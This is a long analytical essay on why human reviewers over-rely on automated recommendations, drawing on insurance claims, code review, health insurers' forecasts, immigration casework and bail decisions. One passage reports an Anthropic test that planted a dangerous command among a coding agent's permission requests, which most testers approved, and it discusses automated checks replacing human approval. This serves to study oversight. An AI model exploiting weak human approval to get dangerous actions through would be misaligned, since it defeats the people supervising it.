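In many workplaces, the tool's recommendation is already on the screen when the reviewer opens the file. A claims officer who sees "refuse" first only has to check whether anything seems wrong with refusing, rather than work out from the customer's papers whether the insurer should pay. She can finish as soon as she sees no obvious problem. Because she never reaches her own decision first, she may not realise that she would have disagreed with the tool. In a related effect that psychologists call *anchoring*, people's estimates shift towards the first figure they see.

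A comparison of two of the medical experiments suggests that making a judgement before seeing the AI's may matter. Rosbach's participants had given their own estimates two weeks earlier, and they switched to the AI's side of the 25% line in only 67 of 560 assessments. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one. By contrast, the radiologists in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues saw the supposed AI category before grading, and when it was wrong, even the most experienced graded most images incorrectly.

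The comparison proves little, because the tasks, tools and scoring were different. Rosbach's participants also saw the AI estimate while making their second judgement, by which time they may have forgotten their first. To isolate the effect of order, a study would have to give the same cases to similar readers, showing the advice first to some and last to others. Whatever its size, the effect is an organisational or design cause, because reviewers seldom choose what appears on the screen when they open a file.

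### Rare errors and repeated requests

As a tool improves, reviewers find fewer errors per hour of checking. If each check takes 12 minutes and one recommendation in five is wrong, a reviewer finds one error an hour. If one in fifty is wrong, she finds one every ten hours, which is more than a day and a half of work at six hours of checking a day. Most days she will find nothing, which will reinforce the loop in the attentional model.

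The error rate also affects how she should respond to a sign that the tool may be wrong. Suppose a certain mismatch in the paperwork is ten times as common among wrong recommendations as among right ones. If one recommendation in five is wrong, the odds of an error are 1 to 4 before she sees the mismatch. The mismatch multiplies them by ten, to 10 to 4, so the tool is probably wrong. If one in fifty is wrong, the odds start at 1 to 49 and rise only to 10 to 49, so the tool is still probably right. If overriding a right recommendation were as harmful as accepting a wrong one, she should override the tool in the first case and accept its recommendation in the second.

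A perfectly rational reviewer will therefore miss a larger share of errors when errors are scarce, even if she looks just as hard. But a 17% chance of error (10 in 59) may still justify a proper 12-minute check, particularly if a wrong refusal would cost the customer thousands of pounds. When errors are rare, she can reasonably require more evidence before an override, but she should still look for it.

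Software agents, which carry out tasks on a user's computer, add frequent interruptions to the problem of rare errors. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can ask its user to approve each command before running it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a piece of work, so they are evidently able to refuse. Many no longer want to be asked, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the permission requests switched off.

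Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove overreliance. To measure errors directly, Anthropic had a research company give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

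This fits the idea that a long run of harmless requests teaches people to stop reading, but fatigue could also explain it. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked quickly anyway. The experiment used a test environment where testers had no files of their own to lose, so programmers at work might do better. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, which it said blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, only one tester in seven stopped an obviously dangerous command, which suggests that an approval button alone provides little protection.

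An employer can change some of these conditions, for instance by asking for approval less often or by planting known errors among the files. A later section examines these remedies.

### A software company that doubled its output

The best field evidence on workload comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A *pull request* is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before someone merges it into the product.

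Pull requests per active developer rose from about 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when the company labelled around 90% of them as AI-authored. The number of developers also grew, so the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review.

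| | Before the surge | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers approved about half of all changes without comment, both before and after the surge. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is expected when people have a fixed amount of time for careful review and the number of changes keeps growing. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so there was more to read each time, though an approval without comment can still follow a careful reading.

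He and colleagues found that, after allowing for size, AI-authored changes were no less likely to get a human review than other changes by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more human comments. This suggests that reviewers were short of time for reviews in general, since if they had trusted AI-written code too much, they should have skipped it more often than other code. The comparison isn't conclusive, because developers may have used AI for different kinds of work.

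Changes that still received a written review also took longer to merge. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of them took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall delays fell again only because more changes bypassed written human review. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so part of the decline in human review resulted from a management decision rather than neglect by reviewers.

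The company's merge, revert and bug-fix rates are evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse when careful review declined. The share of proposed changes that the company merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%. *Reverts*, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Developers also did not follow their AI-authored changes with a disproportionate number of bug fixes in the next week or two. The lost reviews may not have been catching many defects, or the automated reviewers may have been catching the same ones.

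But people revert a change only after they notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide that undoing it is the best repair. With fewer people reading the code, problems may take longer to find. Counting reverts also misses code that works now but will be hard to maintain later. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra ones repaired old faults or new ones. If the number of changes triples while the share reverted barely moves, the company is also undoing nearly three times as many changes. So although the study shows that overloaded reviewers commented on a smaller share of the work, it doesn't show how often they approved something wrong.

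It is also a study of one enthusiastic company with unlimited budgets for AI tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), an analysis of code repositories at 224 organisations, found a similar decline in reviewers' attention. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on changes made with AI, and to 46% on other changes. Unlike He and colleagues, it found that changes made with AI were less likely to get a human review, typically by about eight percentage points. The results may differ because it compared changes made with AI with other changes in general, rather than with changes by the same author.

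The interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that the growing volume of submissions came first and pushed teams towards AI review, although automated reviewers might also have made people careless and encouraged them to submit more.

### Cigna's claim reviews

At the American health insurer Cigna, the problem seems to have been the design of the work more than a lack of time. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The software compares the treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers that treatment necessary. Claims that don't match go to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Many American states require a doctor's review before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds.

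According to company documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit." One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which at 1.2 seconds each would have taken about 40 hours, or roughly an hour per working day.

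She could evidently have checked more claims each day, but not nearly all of them. At the 12 minutes per file used earlier, checking 300,000 claims would take 60,000 hours, or two months' work for about 250 doctors checking files six hours a day. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that manual review would have meant hiring many more medical directors and would be inefficient. Former executives said that processing a denial the traditional way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests in question.

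Before PxDx, Cigna often found it cheaper to pay such claims without looking at them. The software replaced these unchecked payments with unchecked refusals, so patients rather than the insurer bore the cost of errors. One patient, himself a doctor, appealed against the refusal of a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an independent reviewer found the test necessary. One successful appeal does not show how many other refusals were wrong, and because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, it would have had little chance of finding out.

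Cigna disputes this account. In a public reply, it said that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, is used after treatment and automatically pays 94% of the claims it handles. Doctors can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected diagnosis code, and patients usually owe nothing extra if their doctor belongs to Cigna's network. Cigna described the software as simple sorting technology, with no algorithms or artificial intelligence, and denied that its medical directors have any incentive to refuse claims.

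Parts of Cigna's reply bear on how much harm the system did, because a clerical mismatch that a doctor's office can fix with a new code is less serious than a refused operation. Whether the system used artificial intelligence matters less here, since people can over-rely on a lookup table as easily as on a neural network. Cigna also said that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, but it gave no figure for how long a review takes. If the 1.2-second average is accurate, no doctor could have compared those claims with a patient's records, whatever their experience or temperament.

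Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* reported in spring 2025 that Judge Dale Drozd had let them pursue claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in plan members' interests). He dismissed the claims for denied benefits but allowed the patients to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reported that he also accepted Cigna's argument that three of the named plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment.

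The case has not yet gone to trial. *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides filed that August, gives a trial date of 30 November 2027 and records that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reported that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of three million people. Under the proposed timetable, the two sides will argue over that request until March 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

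### Whether a heavy load only exposes weak reviewers

Some people still check well under a heavy load. Of Anthropic's testers, 143 blocked the dangerous command, and some of them must have answered many harmless requests first. Someone who favours individual causes could argue that the load only reveals who was already careless.

When there isn't enough time to check every file, though, better reviewers alone can't solve the problem. If the insurer replaced its five reviewers with exceptional ones who needed only eight minutes per check, they would check 225 of the 400 files and leave 175 unchecked. Hiring better people would help, but most of the improvement the insurer needs would have to come from other changes.

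The evidence also points to a change in how typical people behave, rather than in a careless few. At the software company, the median reviewer's silent approvals doubled. A few careless colleagues could have raised the average but would hardly have moved the median. The comparison is imperfect because the pool of reviewers had grown by half, and the newcomers may have been less thorough. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved the dangerous command, so the weakness was not limited to a few people. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, likewise found automation bias in teams as well as individuals.

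It is a fair objection that people may differ in how much load they can bear. To find out, we would have to watch the same reviewers under light and heavy loads. The employer should look at whom it hires and trains if a few got much worse while the rest held steady, and at the workload if nearly everyone got worse. We can't tell from Anthropic's experiment which is the case, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, and those who caught it may have been vigilant or may just have happened to be reading at that moment.

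Someone who checks well under a heavy workload may also finish less work. An officer who gives every file its full 12 minutes will finish 30 a day, while colleagues who clear their share of the 400 finish 80. Whether she keeps working that way depends largely on how her employer handles the 50 files she doesn't finish.

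## Incentives: when accepting without checking pays the worker

If an employer counts finished files but not the mistakes caught in them, a careful officer has good reason to speed up, because the extra minutes she spends checking mean she finishes fewer files and she gets no credit for the mistakes she catches.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) turn this reasoning into a formula in *When Thinking Pays Off*. They conclude that even a perfectly rational worker with complete information will sometimes accept answers from a tool less accurate than she is.

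### The acceptance rule

In their model, a worker sees a tool's answer to a case and either accepts it or works the case out herself. Her choice depends on five quantities:

- P_AI is the probability that the tool's answer is right.
- P_H is the probability that her own answer would be right if she worked the case out.
- γ (gamma) is her reward for a right result.
- β (beta) is her penalty for a wrong result.
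- λ (lambda) is what the work costs her in time or mental effort.

The last three are in the same unit, which could be money. Her possible payoffs are as follows.

| | Result is right | Result is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts the tool's answer | γ | −β |
| She works the case out | γ − λ | −β − λ |

On average, accepting earns her P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β, which simplifies to P_AI(γ + β) − β. Working the case out earns her P_H(γ + β) − β − λ. She accepts when the first amount is at least as large as the second. The −β cancels, and dividing by γ + β gives the rule:

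P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Her stakes, γ + β, are the difference it makes to her whether the result is right or wrong. If the work took no effort, she would accept the tool's result only when the tool was at least as accurate as she was. Because it does, she will accept results from a less accurate tool, and she will tolerate more errors as the work gets harder or her stakes get smaller.

Suppose the claims officer would decide 95% of a certain kind of claim correctly if she worked them out herself, and the tool gets 91% right. Her stakes are 10, and the effort of working out a claim counts as a loss of 0.5 to her. She accepts the tool's answer because its accuracy is above the threshold of 0.95 − 0.5/10 = 0.90. Working out the claim would make her four percentage points more likely to be right, which is worth 0.4 to her, less than the 0.5 she would lose in effort.

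Suppose a wrong decision costs her employer more, so that the employer's stakes are 100, while the cost of the work is the same. The employer's threshold is then 0.95 − 0.5/100 = 0.945. The tool is below that threshold, so the employer would want her to work the claim out. The same four points are worth 4 to the employer (0.04 × 100). She would want to work the claim out only if her own stakes were above 12.5 (0.5 ÷ 0.04).

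An equally skilled colleague with the same stakes would also accept without checking, and the officer would check if her stakes were higher. Both tests from the first section therefore point to an organisational cause, the gap between stakes of 10 and stakes of 100. The employer controls much of that gap through what it pays for, measures and punishes. But closing the gap would protect customers only if the employer itself loses from the error, and an insurer may not lose when a customer doesn't contest a wrong refusal.

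Holstein and colleagues define overreliance as accepting an answer when the worker's own judgement would have been better. The definition used here is narrower because it also requires that checking would have been worth the effort. For example, if the tool were right 94.7% of the time, the officer would still be slightly more accurate, but even the employer with stakes of 100 would prefer to save her the effort of checking.

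Workload affects the rule through λ, because each check is a greater burden on an officer when other files are waiting. Holstein and colleagues are particularly concerned about medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where large caseloads and time pressure keep the burden of effort high. In their experiment, described in a later section, bonuses for independent work made people accept AI advice less often.

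The rule assumes that the worker knows both probabilities. In the model, the tool gives a *calibrated* confidence figure with each answer, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Many real tools give no such figure, and people can misjudge their own accuracy. The rule also can't easily explain why the students in the 1999 flight experiment followed their aid's wrong instructions even though they thought it was less reliable than it was.

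The model also leaves out quick, partial checks, since the worker must either accept the answer or redo the whole case. Suppose the officer could glance at the payment ledger with an effort of 0.1, and that this would expose half of the tool's errors without raising any false alarms. She would then work out only the exposed claims, with the usual effort of 0.5 each. The tool is wrong on 9% of claims, so she would redo 4.5% and get 95% of those right, raising her accuracy from 91% to about 95.3%. With stakes of 10, the improvement is worth about 0.43 per claim to her, while the glances and extra work take an effort of about 0.12. Even an officer who would otherwise never redo a claim should therefore look at the ledger, unless her stakes are below about 3. When workers skip checks this easy, either the result hardly matters to them or there is another explanation, perhaps the attentional model.

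### Better tools and less effort

A worker following the acceptance rule will accept the tool's answers more often as the tool improves. This does no harm if she accepts only correct answers. But she often has to decide how carefully to check an answer before she knows whether it is right, and a better tool gives her less reason to check.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer who wants to find a good option among several, such as the best candidate for a job. The tool finds it with probability E. The worker finds it with probability e, which she can raise by trying harder. If she likes the tool's choice as much as her own, her effort matters only when the tool fails. Her benefit from trying harder is then proportional to 1 − E, so her effort falls as the tool improves. Economists call two such inputs *substitutes*,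 because having more of one reduces the use of the other.

The decline in effort can cancel out the benefit of the tool. In the simplest version of the model, the worker and the employer want the same thing, and the worker's effort is 1 − E, where E is the tool's probability of success. With no tool, she always finds the good option. With a tool that succeeds half the time, she finds it in only half of the remaining cases, so together they succeed 75% of the time. With a tool that succeeds 90% of the time, they succeed 91% of the time. An employer might therefore prefer a weaker tool, or none. Athey and colleagues also describe conditions in which an employer would gain from a biased tool, because the worker dislikes its choices enough to keep looking for something better.

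These percentages depend on a convenient assumption about how burdensome effort is, and they leave out the worker's benefit from having less to do. The paper is purely theoretical, with no data on real workers. The direction of the effect is a more robust result and can be tested.

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a working paper from the early 2020s, tested it on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided which candidates to interview, solely on mathematical ability. Dell’Acqua had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew every candidate's real score. He randomly gave recruiters a perfect tool, a "good" one that was right about 85% of the time, a "bad" one that was right about 75% of the time, or no tool. He told them how accurate their tool was, and they practised on 12 applications before the 32 that counted.

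Recruiters with the good tool followed it more often than those with the bad tool and spent less time on each application. Their decisions were also somewhat worse, but the difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, not on whether the decision was right. So the evidence that a better tool reduced effort is stronger than the evidence that it made decisions worse.

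Most of the bad tool's advantage came from experienced recruiters, who were more willing to override its advice and made better decisions by doing so. With the perfect tool, every override was a mistake, so the same independence made them less accurate than inexperienced colleagues.

In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with either AI tool did better on average than those with none, so the results give employers no reason to go without an 85% tool. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), exaggerates the result by claiming that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or no AI.

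Dell'Acqua did reward accuracy, but not by much. He paid the recruiters their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20. The full bonus came to about 63 cents for each of the 32 applications that counted, which the average recruiter would earn in 56 seconds at the hourly rate. On the acceptance rule, stakes this small would justify very little extra reading. We can't tell from the experiment whether recruiters who stood to lose a client over a bad choice would have relaxed in the same way. Its tools were also simple prediction programs with a stated accuracy, whereas many current tools give persuasive written reasons and no accuracy figure.

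### A target for matching the forecast

In the acceptance rule, the worker's reward depends on whether the result is right. Employers can also directly reward workers for agreeing with the tool. Journalists and patients' families have accused naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, of doing this.

NaviHealth manages care for older people who leave hospital for a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. Many of them belong to Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of America's public health insurance for the over-65s. The company's software, nH Predict, predicts how many days of care each patient will need by comparing them with a database of six million others.

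*Denied by AI*, an investigative series by the medical news organisation STAT, reported that naviHealth set an overall target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted days. Employees were under pressure to follow the predictions almost exactly or lose their jobs. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, says the target was for 2023 and appeared in internal company documents.

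A margin of 1% is very small. nH Predict forecast a stay of 16.6 days for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder, and 1% of that is four hours. An overall target gives staff more freedom in a single case, because a short stay can offset a long one. But someone managing 30 patients with forecasts like Walter's would have a total margin of only about five days.

If the reports are accurate, an employee who gave a patient another week hurt her own figures equally whether she was right or wrong. Her skill at judging patients would no longer affect her reward, so P_H would drop out of her calculation. The employee who looked hardest for patients the forecast did not fit would be the most likely to miss the target.

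Walter's case shows that a forecast can influence decisions without such a target. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, which reprints STAT's articles, describes how her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. That was in 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth. Medical notes from that month recorded that she was in extreme pain and could not dress or go to the bathroom by herself. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6-day forecast in concluding that she no longer qualified for care. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her thousands of dollars.

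NaviHealth told STAT that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions, and that the tool is a guide to help families and care providers understand what a patient may need. UnitedHealth similarly told Healthcare Dive that it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and that the lawsuit against it has no merit. These answers do not address the alleged target. People can have strong reasons to follow a forecast even when it is formally only a guide.

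The families of two patients who had died brought that lawsuit in November 2023. Their *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used the 1% target to limit its employees' discretion, and disciplined and dismissed those who deviated from the forecasts. A *Complaint* (2023) against Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, makes the same allegation but cites STAT's article about UnitedHealth. The two lawsuits therefore don't independently confirm that the target existed.

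In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim let the breach of contract claims against UnitedHealth continue (HEALTH CARE un-covered). In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents, granting at least part of the plaintiffs' request in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). In August 2026, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add another defence (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026).

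The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court for permission to represent a wider class of patients. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) requires both sides to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. No trial has yet tested the allegations about the target.

### When only disagreement needs a reason

An employer can discourage overrides without setting any target. The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend cases and actions to immigration officials. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained the tool's training manuals under freedom of information law. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that, according to these manuals, officials had to give a written explanation if they rejected a recommendation about returning someone to their home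 country, but not if they accepted it.

An official who disagrees with the tool has extra work to do, because each rejection needs an explanation. If an explanation takes five minutes, an official who rejects 12 recommendations in a day spends an hour on explanations, while a colleague who accepts all 12 can use that hour to clear other cases. Privacy International feared that officials would rubber-stamp recommendations because accepting them was easier.

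The Home Office described IPIC as a rules-based workflow tool and said that a caseworker individually assesses every recommendation. In 2025, Privacy International complained to the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator. The manuals are evidence of an incentive to accept recommendations, but they don't show how often officials accepted wrong ones.

Requiring officials to give reasons for overrides also helps an employer find faults in the tool and discourages officials from acting on prejudice or habit. But an employer could get the same benefits by asking for a short reason for every decision, or for a random sample of decisions that includes acceptances, so that officials would save no time by agreeing with the tool.

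Figures on how often officials overrule a computer are rare, but one exists for Poland. In 2014, the country's job centres began using a computer system to sort unemployed people into three categories, based on their personal details and interview answers. The category determined what help they could get, and people in the third were eligible for very little. Clerks could change the computer's choice, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that studied the system, reported that they did so in 0.58% of cases.

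Clerks' reasons for not changing the computer's category included a lack of time, fear of repercussions from their supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. The first two are organisational, since they concern workload and how managers treated clerks who overrode the system. The belief in objectivity looks more like an individual cause, but it may have come from how the government presented the system. We don't know how much each reason contributed, and clerks who hadn't thought about the category may have found it easier to mention their workload.

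Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because a ministerial regulation, rather than an act of parliament, set out what data it could use. The ruling therefore did not decide whether a clerk who changes one category in 170 provides meaningful human review. The government abandoned the system the following year.

### Targets for using AI

In 2025 and 2026, some employers began to measure whether their staff used AI. Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, told employees in April 2025 that he expected everyone to use it and would make it part of their performance reviews. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in August 2025 that he had dismissed engineers who had not tried the company's AI coding tools by his deadline and had no good excuse. Meta told staff that their 2026 reviews would consider what they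 had achieved with AI. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that the consulting firm Accenture was tracking how often some senior staff logged in to its AI tools and would consider regular use when deciding promotions.

These policies encourage use but do not necessarily encourage overreliance. An engineer who asks an AI tool for a draft and then checks every line still meets a target for logging in. Managers may also have good reason to set such a target, since people often avoid unfamiliar tools that would help them.

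The incentive to skip checks depends on what the employer measures. A target for logging in doesn't reward skipping a check, but a target for the share of code written by AI does, because an engineer who rejects a bad suggestion and writes the code herself lowers her score. A target for total output also discourages checking, because it takes time that could go towards producing more. This may help explain why written reviews became rarer at the software company that set out to double its productivity, though no comparison group there worked without the target.

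A worker may also read more into a policy than it requires. If her chief executive has dismissed people for not using AI, she may hesitate to report that the AI keeps making mistakes. This is plausible, but the announcements alone are not evidence that it happens. The next section covers the outages at Amazon, where press reports and the company disagreed about the part AI tools played.

### Agreement as protection from blame

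The acceptance rule uses the same penalty, β, for every wrong result, but people may face more blame for a mistake they made by rejecting the tool's advice than for one they made by following it.

The officer in the worked example gets a reward of 5 for a right result. If she loses 5 for any mistake, her stakes are 10, as before, and working the claim out gains her 0.4 on average over accepting the tool's answer, before subtracting effort. If she instead loses 5 for a mistake when she followed the tool but 15 when she decided for herself, accepting gives her 0.91 × 5 − 0.09 × 5 = 4.1 on average. Working the claim out gives her 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 15 = 4.0, before subtracting effort. She now does better by accepting the less accurate tool's answer even if the work takes no effort, so more time or a smaller caseload would not change her choice.

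Evidence for this kind of protection comes from bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received a recommendation based on a risk score in some cases but not in others. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright found that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by about 40% in marginal cases.

Albright argues that following an official recommendation let judges shift some of the blame for a mistake onto it. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the mistake is public and may damage the judge's reputation. Wrongly jailing someone rarely attracts the same publicity, because nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released.

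The judges were not necessarily over-relying on the tool. Fear of blame may previously have made them jail people they thought they should release, and the recommendations may have freed them to follow their own judgement. Protection from blame makes people agree with a tool more often. Whether this improves decisions depends on how good the tool is and what they were afraid of before.

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, published by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in 2025, more directly examined the penalty for disagreement. The study gave American adults, acting as mock jurors, a description of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. In some versions, an AI tool had found the abnormality but the radiologist had disagreed. In others, the AI had missed it too, or the radiologist had worked without AI.

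In a case about a missed brain bleed, about 73% of participants sided with the patient if the AI had found the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had also missed it. A missed lung cancer produced a smaller difference in the same direction. When the radiologist had used no AI, about 56% sided with the patient in the brain bleed case, which was not significantly different from the 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed. So participants were much more likely to side against the radiologist if he had contradicted a tool that turned out to be right, but having a tool that agreed with him gave him little protection compared with having no tool.

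A radiologist who knew of these results would have a reason to report everything the AI marked, even features she was fairly sure were harmless. The patient would then face further scans and worry. The experiment did not test how jurors would treat a doctor who ordered unnecessary treatment because of an AI's false alarm, so we can't say that following the tool is always safer for the doctor. Its participants also read a short summary and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other. Still, radiologists have to guess how a jury would react, and even an exaggerated fear of lawsuits can influence how they work.

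### Whether few overrides mean that the tool is right

The Polish clerks rarely changed the computer's choice, possibly because it was rarely wrong. Overrides should be rare when a tool is good, and the previous section showed that a rational reviewer needs stronger evidence to override a tool that rarely errs.

The override rate alone can't settle the matter. Even if clerks made only justified changes, the Polish figure of 0.58% could mean that the computer was wrong in 0.58% of cases and clerks corrected every error, or that it was wrong in 10% of cases and clerks corrected about one error in 17. The figure would also miss cases where a clerk changed an answer during the interview to get the category she wanted, before the computer had made its choice.

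Appeals provide some outside evidence about the quality of decisions, but they are easy to misread. The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from the lawsuit against UnitedHealth. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the figure is the share of challenged denials that were later reversed, and the plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If every patient who did not appeal had received the right decision, the true error rate would be about 0.18%. It could also be far higher, because many sick and elderly people with a good case never appeal, so the reversals provide almost no evidence about the other 99.8% of patients.

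Better figures exist for a related decision, whether to admit someone to a skilled nursing facility in the first place. HHS OIG, an American government watchdog, examined denials of admission in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026) summarises the results for 19 companies in June 2024. The companies denied 12% of requests, patients or their care providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the companies reversed 95% of those they reconsidered.

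Even if every unchallenged refusal was right, the companies reversed about 17% of all refusals (0.18 × 0.95). Some reversals may have followed new medical evidence rather than a mistake by the first reviewer. The figures also cover companies and reviewers in general, not just those who used nH Predict, and concern admission rather than length of stay. But they make it hard to assume that a refusal was probably right because nobody changed it before it reached the patient.

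Albright's study of judges avoids some of these difficulties because it compares decisions made with and without a recommendation. Judges were more lenient when they had a recommendation, which shows that it changed their decisions. Counting how often they agreed with it could not have shown this. A similar comparison could be made at naviHealth between decisions before and after the reported 1% target. If staff extended stays beyond the forecast much less often after the target, although their patients were just as ill and the software had not improved, the tool's accuracy could not explain the change.

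## Telling the causes apart: comparisons between people, workplaces and accidents

Comparing decisions before and after an employer sets a new target can reveal an organisational cause, because the conditions change while the people stay the same. Many studies cover a single workplace or laboratory, where everybody has much the same caseload and rules. These studies can detect differences between people, but not the effect of conditions that never vary, however large that effect is.

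### The same figures from different causes

Suppose the insurer uses the same tool in two offices. In the quiet office, five officers miss 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% of the tool's wrong recommendations. In the busy office, another five miss 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80%.

A psychologist who studies only the quiet office will find that the worst officer misses three times as many errors as the best. All five officers have the same caseload, so caseload explains none of the variation between them, and she may conclude that overreliance depends on the person. A psychologist who studies only the busy office will find the same 20-point range and may conclude the same. Only someone who compares the offices will see that officers miss an average of 20% of errors in the quiet one and 70% in the busy one, a difference of 50 points. Explaining why one officer misses more errors than her neighbour is a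 different task from explaining why everyone in the office misses so many.

Statisticians often describe such data by the share of the *variance* (the average squared distance from the mean) that each factor explains. The variance within each office is 50. Each office's average is 25 points from the overall average of 45%, which adds 625 (25 squared), so the difference between the offices accounts for 625 out of 675, or 93%. But this share depends on how many people work in each office. If 99 officers in every 100 worked in the busy office, with the same spread of results within each office, the difference between the offices would account for only about a third of the variance. The share of variance explained is therefore a poor guide to what an employer could achieve, because a lighter load might still lower the figure for each officer there by 50 points.

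The same figures could also arise if load had no effect, for example if experienced officers avoided the busy office and the recruits who filled it would miss 60% to 80% of errors at any pace. Halving the recruits' caseload would then not help, and anyone comparing the offices would attribute to load a 50-point difference that came from a lack of skill. Telling the two explanations apart would require changing the load or moving the officers.

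Differences between people can also be due to chance. If each officer receives ten wrong recommendations and has the same 20% chance of missing each one, about one officer in nine will miss none and about one in eight will miss four or more. A manager who ranked them after a month would be rewarding some officers and retraining others because of luck.

### When load harms only some people

So far, load has affected everyone equally or nobody. Suppose instead that it affects only one of two officers, Ann and Ben.

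| | Errors missed with a light load | Errors missed with a heavy load |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10% | 10% |
| Ben | 10% | 70% |

Ben's miss rate is 60 points higher under a heavy load than under a light one. Either lightening his load or giving his files to Ann would remove the whole increase. If we credited each cause with the errors that its removal would prevent, the load and Ben would each account for 100% of the increase, or 200% in total. Splitting the increase equally between them would be arbitrary, because removing either one would prevent all of it.

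The average effect of load on the two officers is 30 points, which describes neither of them. The employer can decide what to do without dividing up the blame, but it needs to know how many of its officers resemble Ben, whether it can identify them in advance, and whether lighter loads would cost more than moving those officers to other work. If four officers in ten are like Ben, the team misses 34% of errors under a heavy load and 10% under a light one. Replacing those four with people like Ann would also bring the rate down to 10%, if the employer could find and keep such people.
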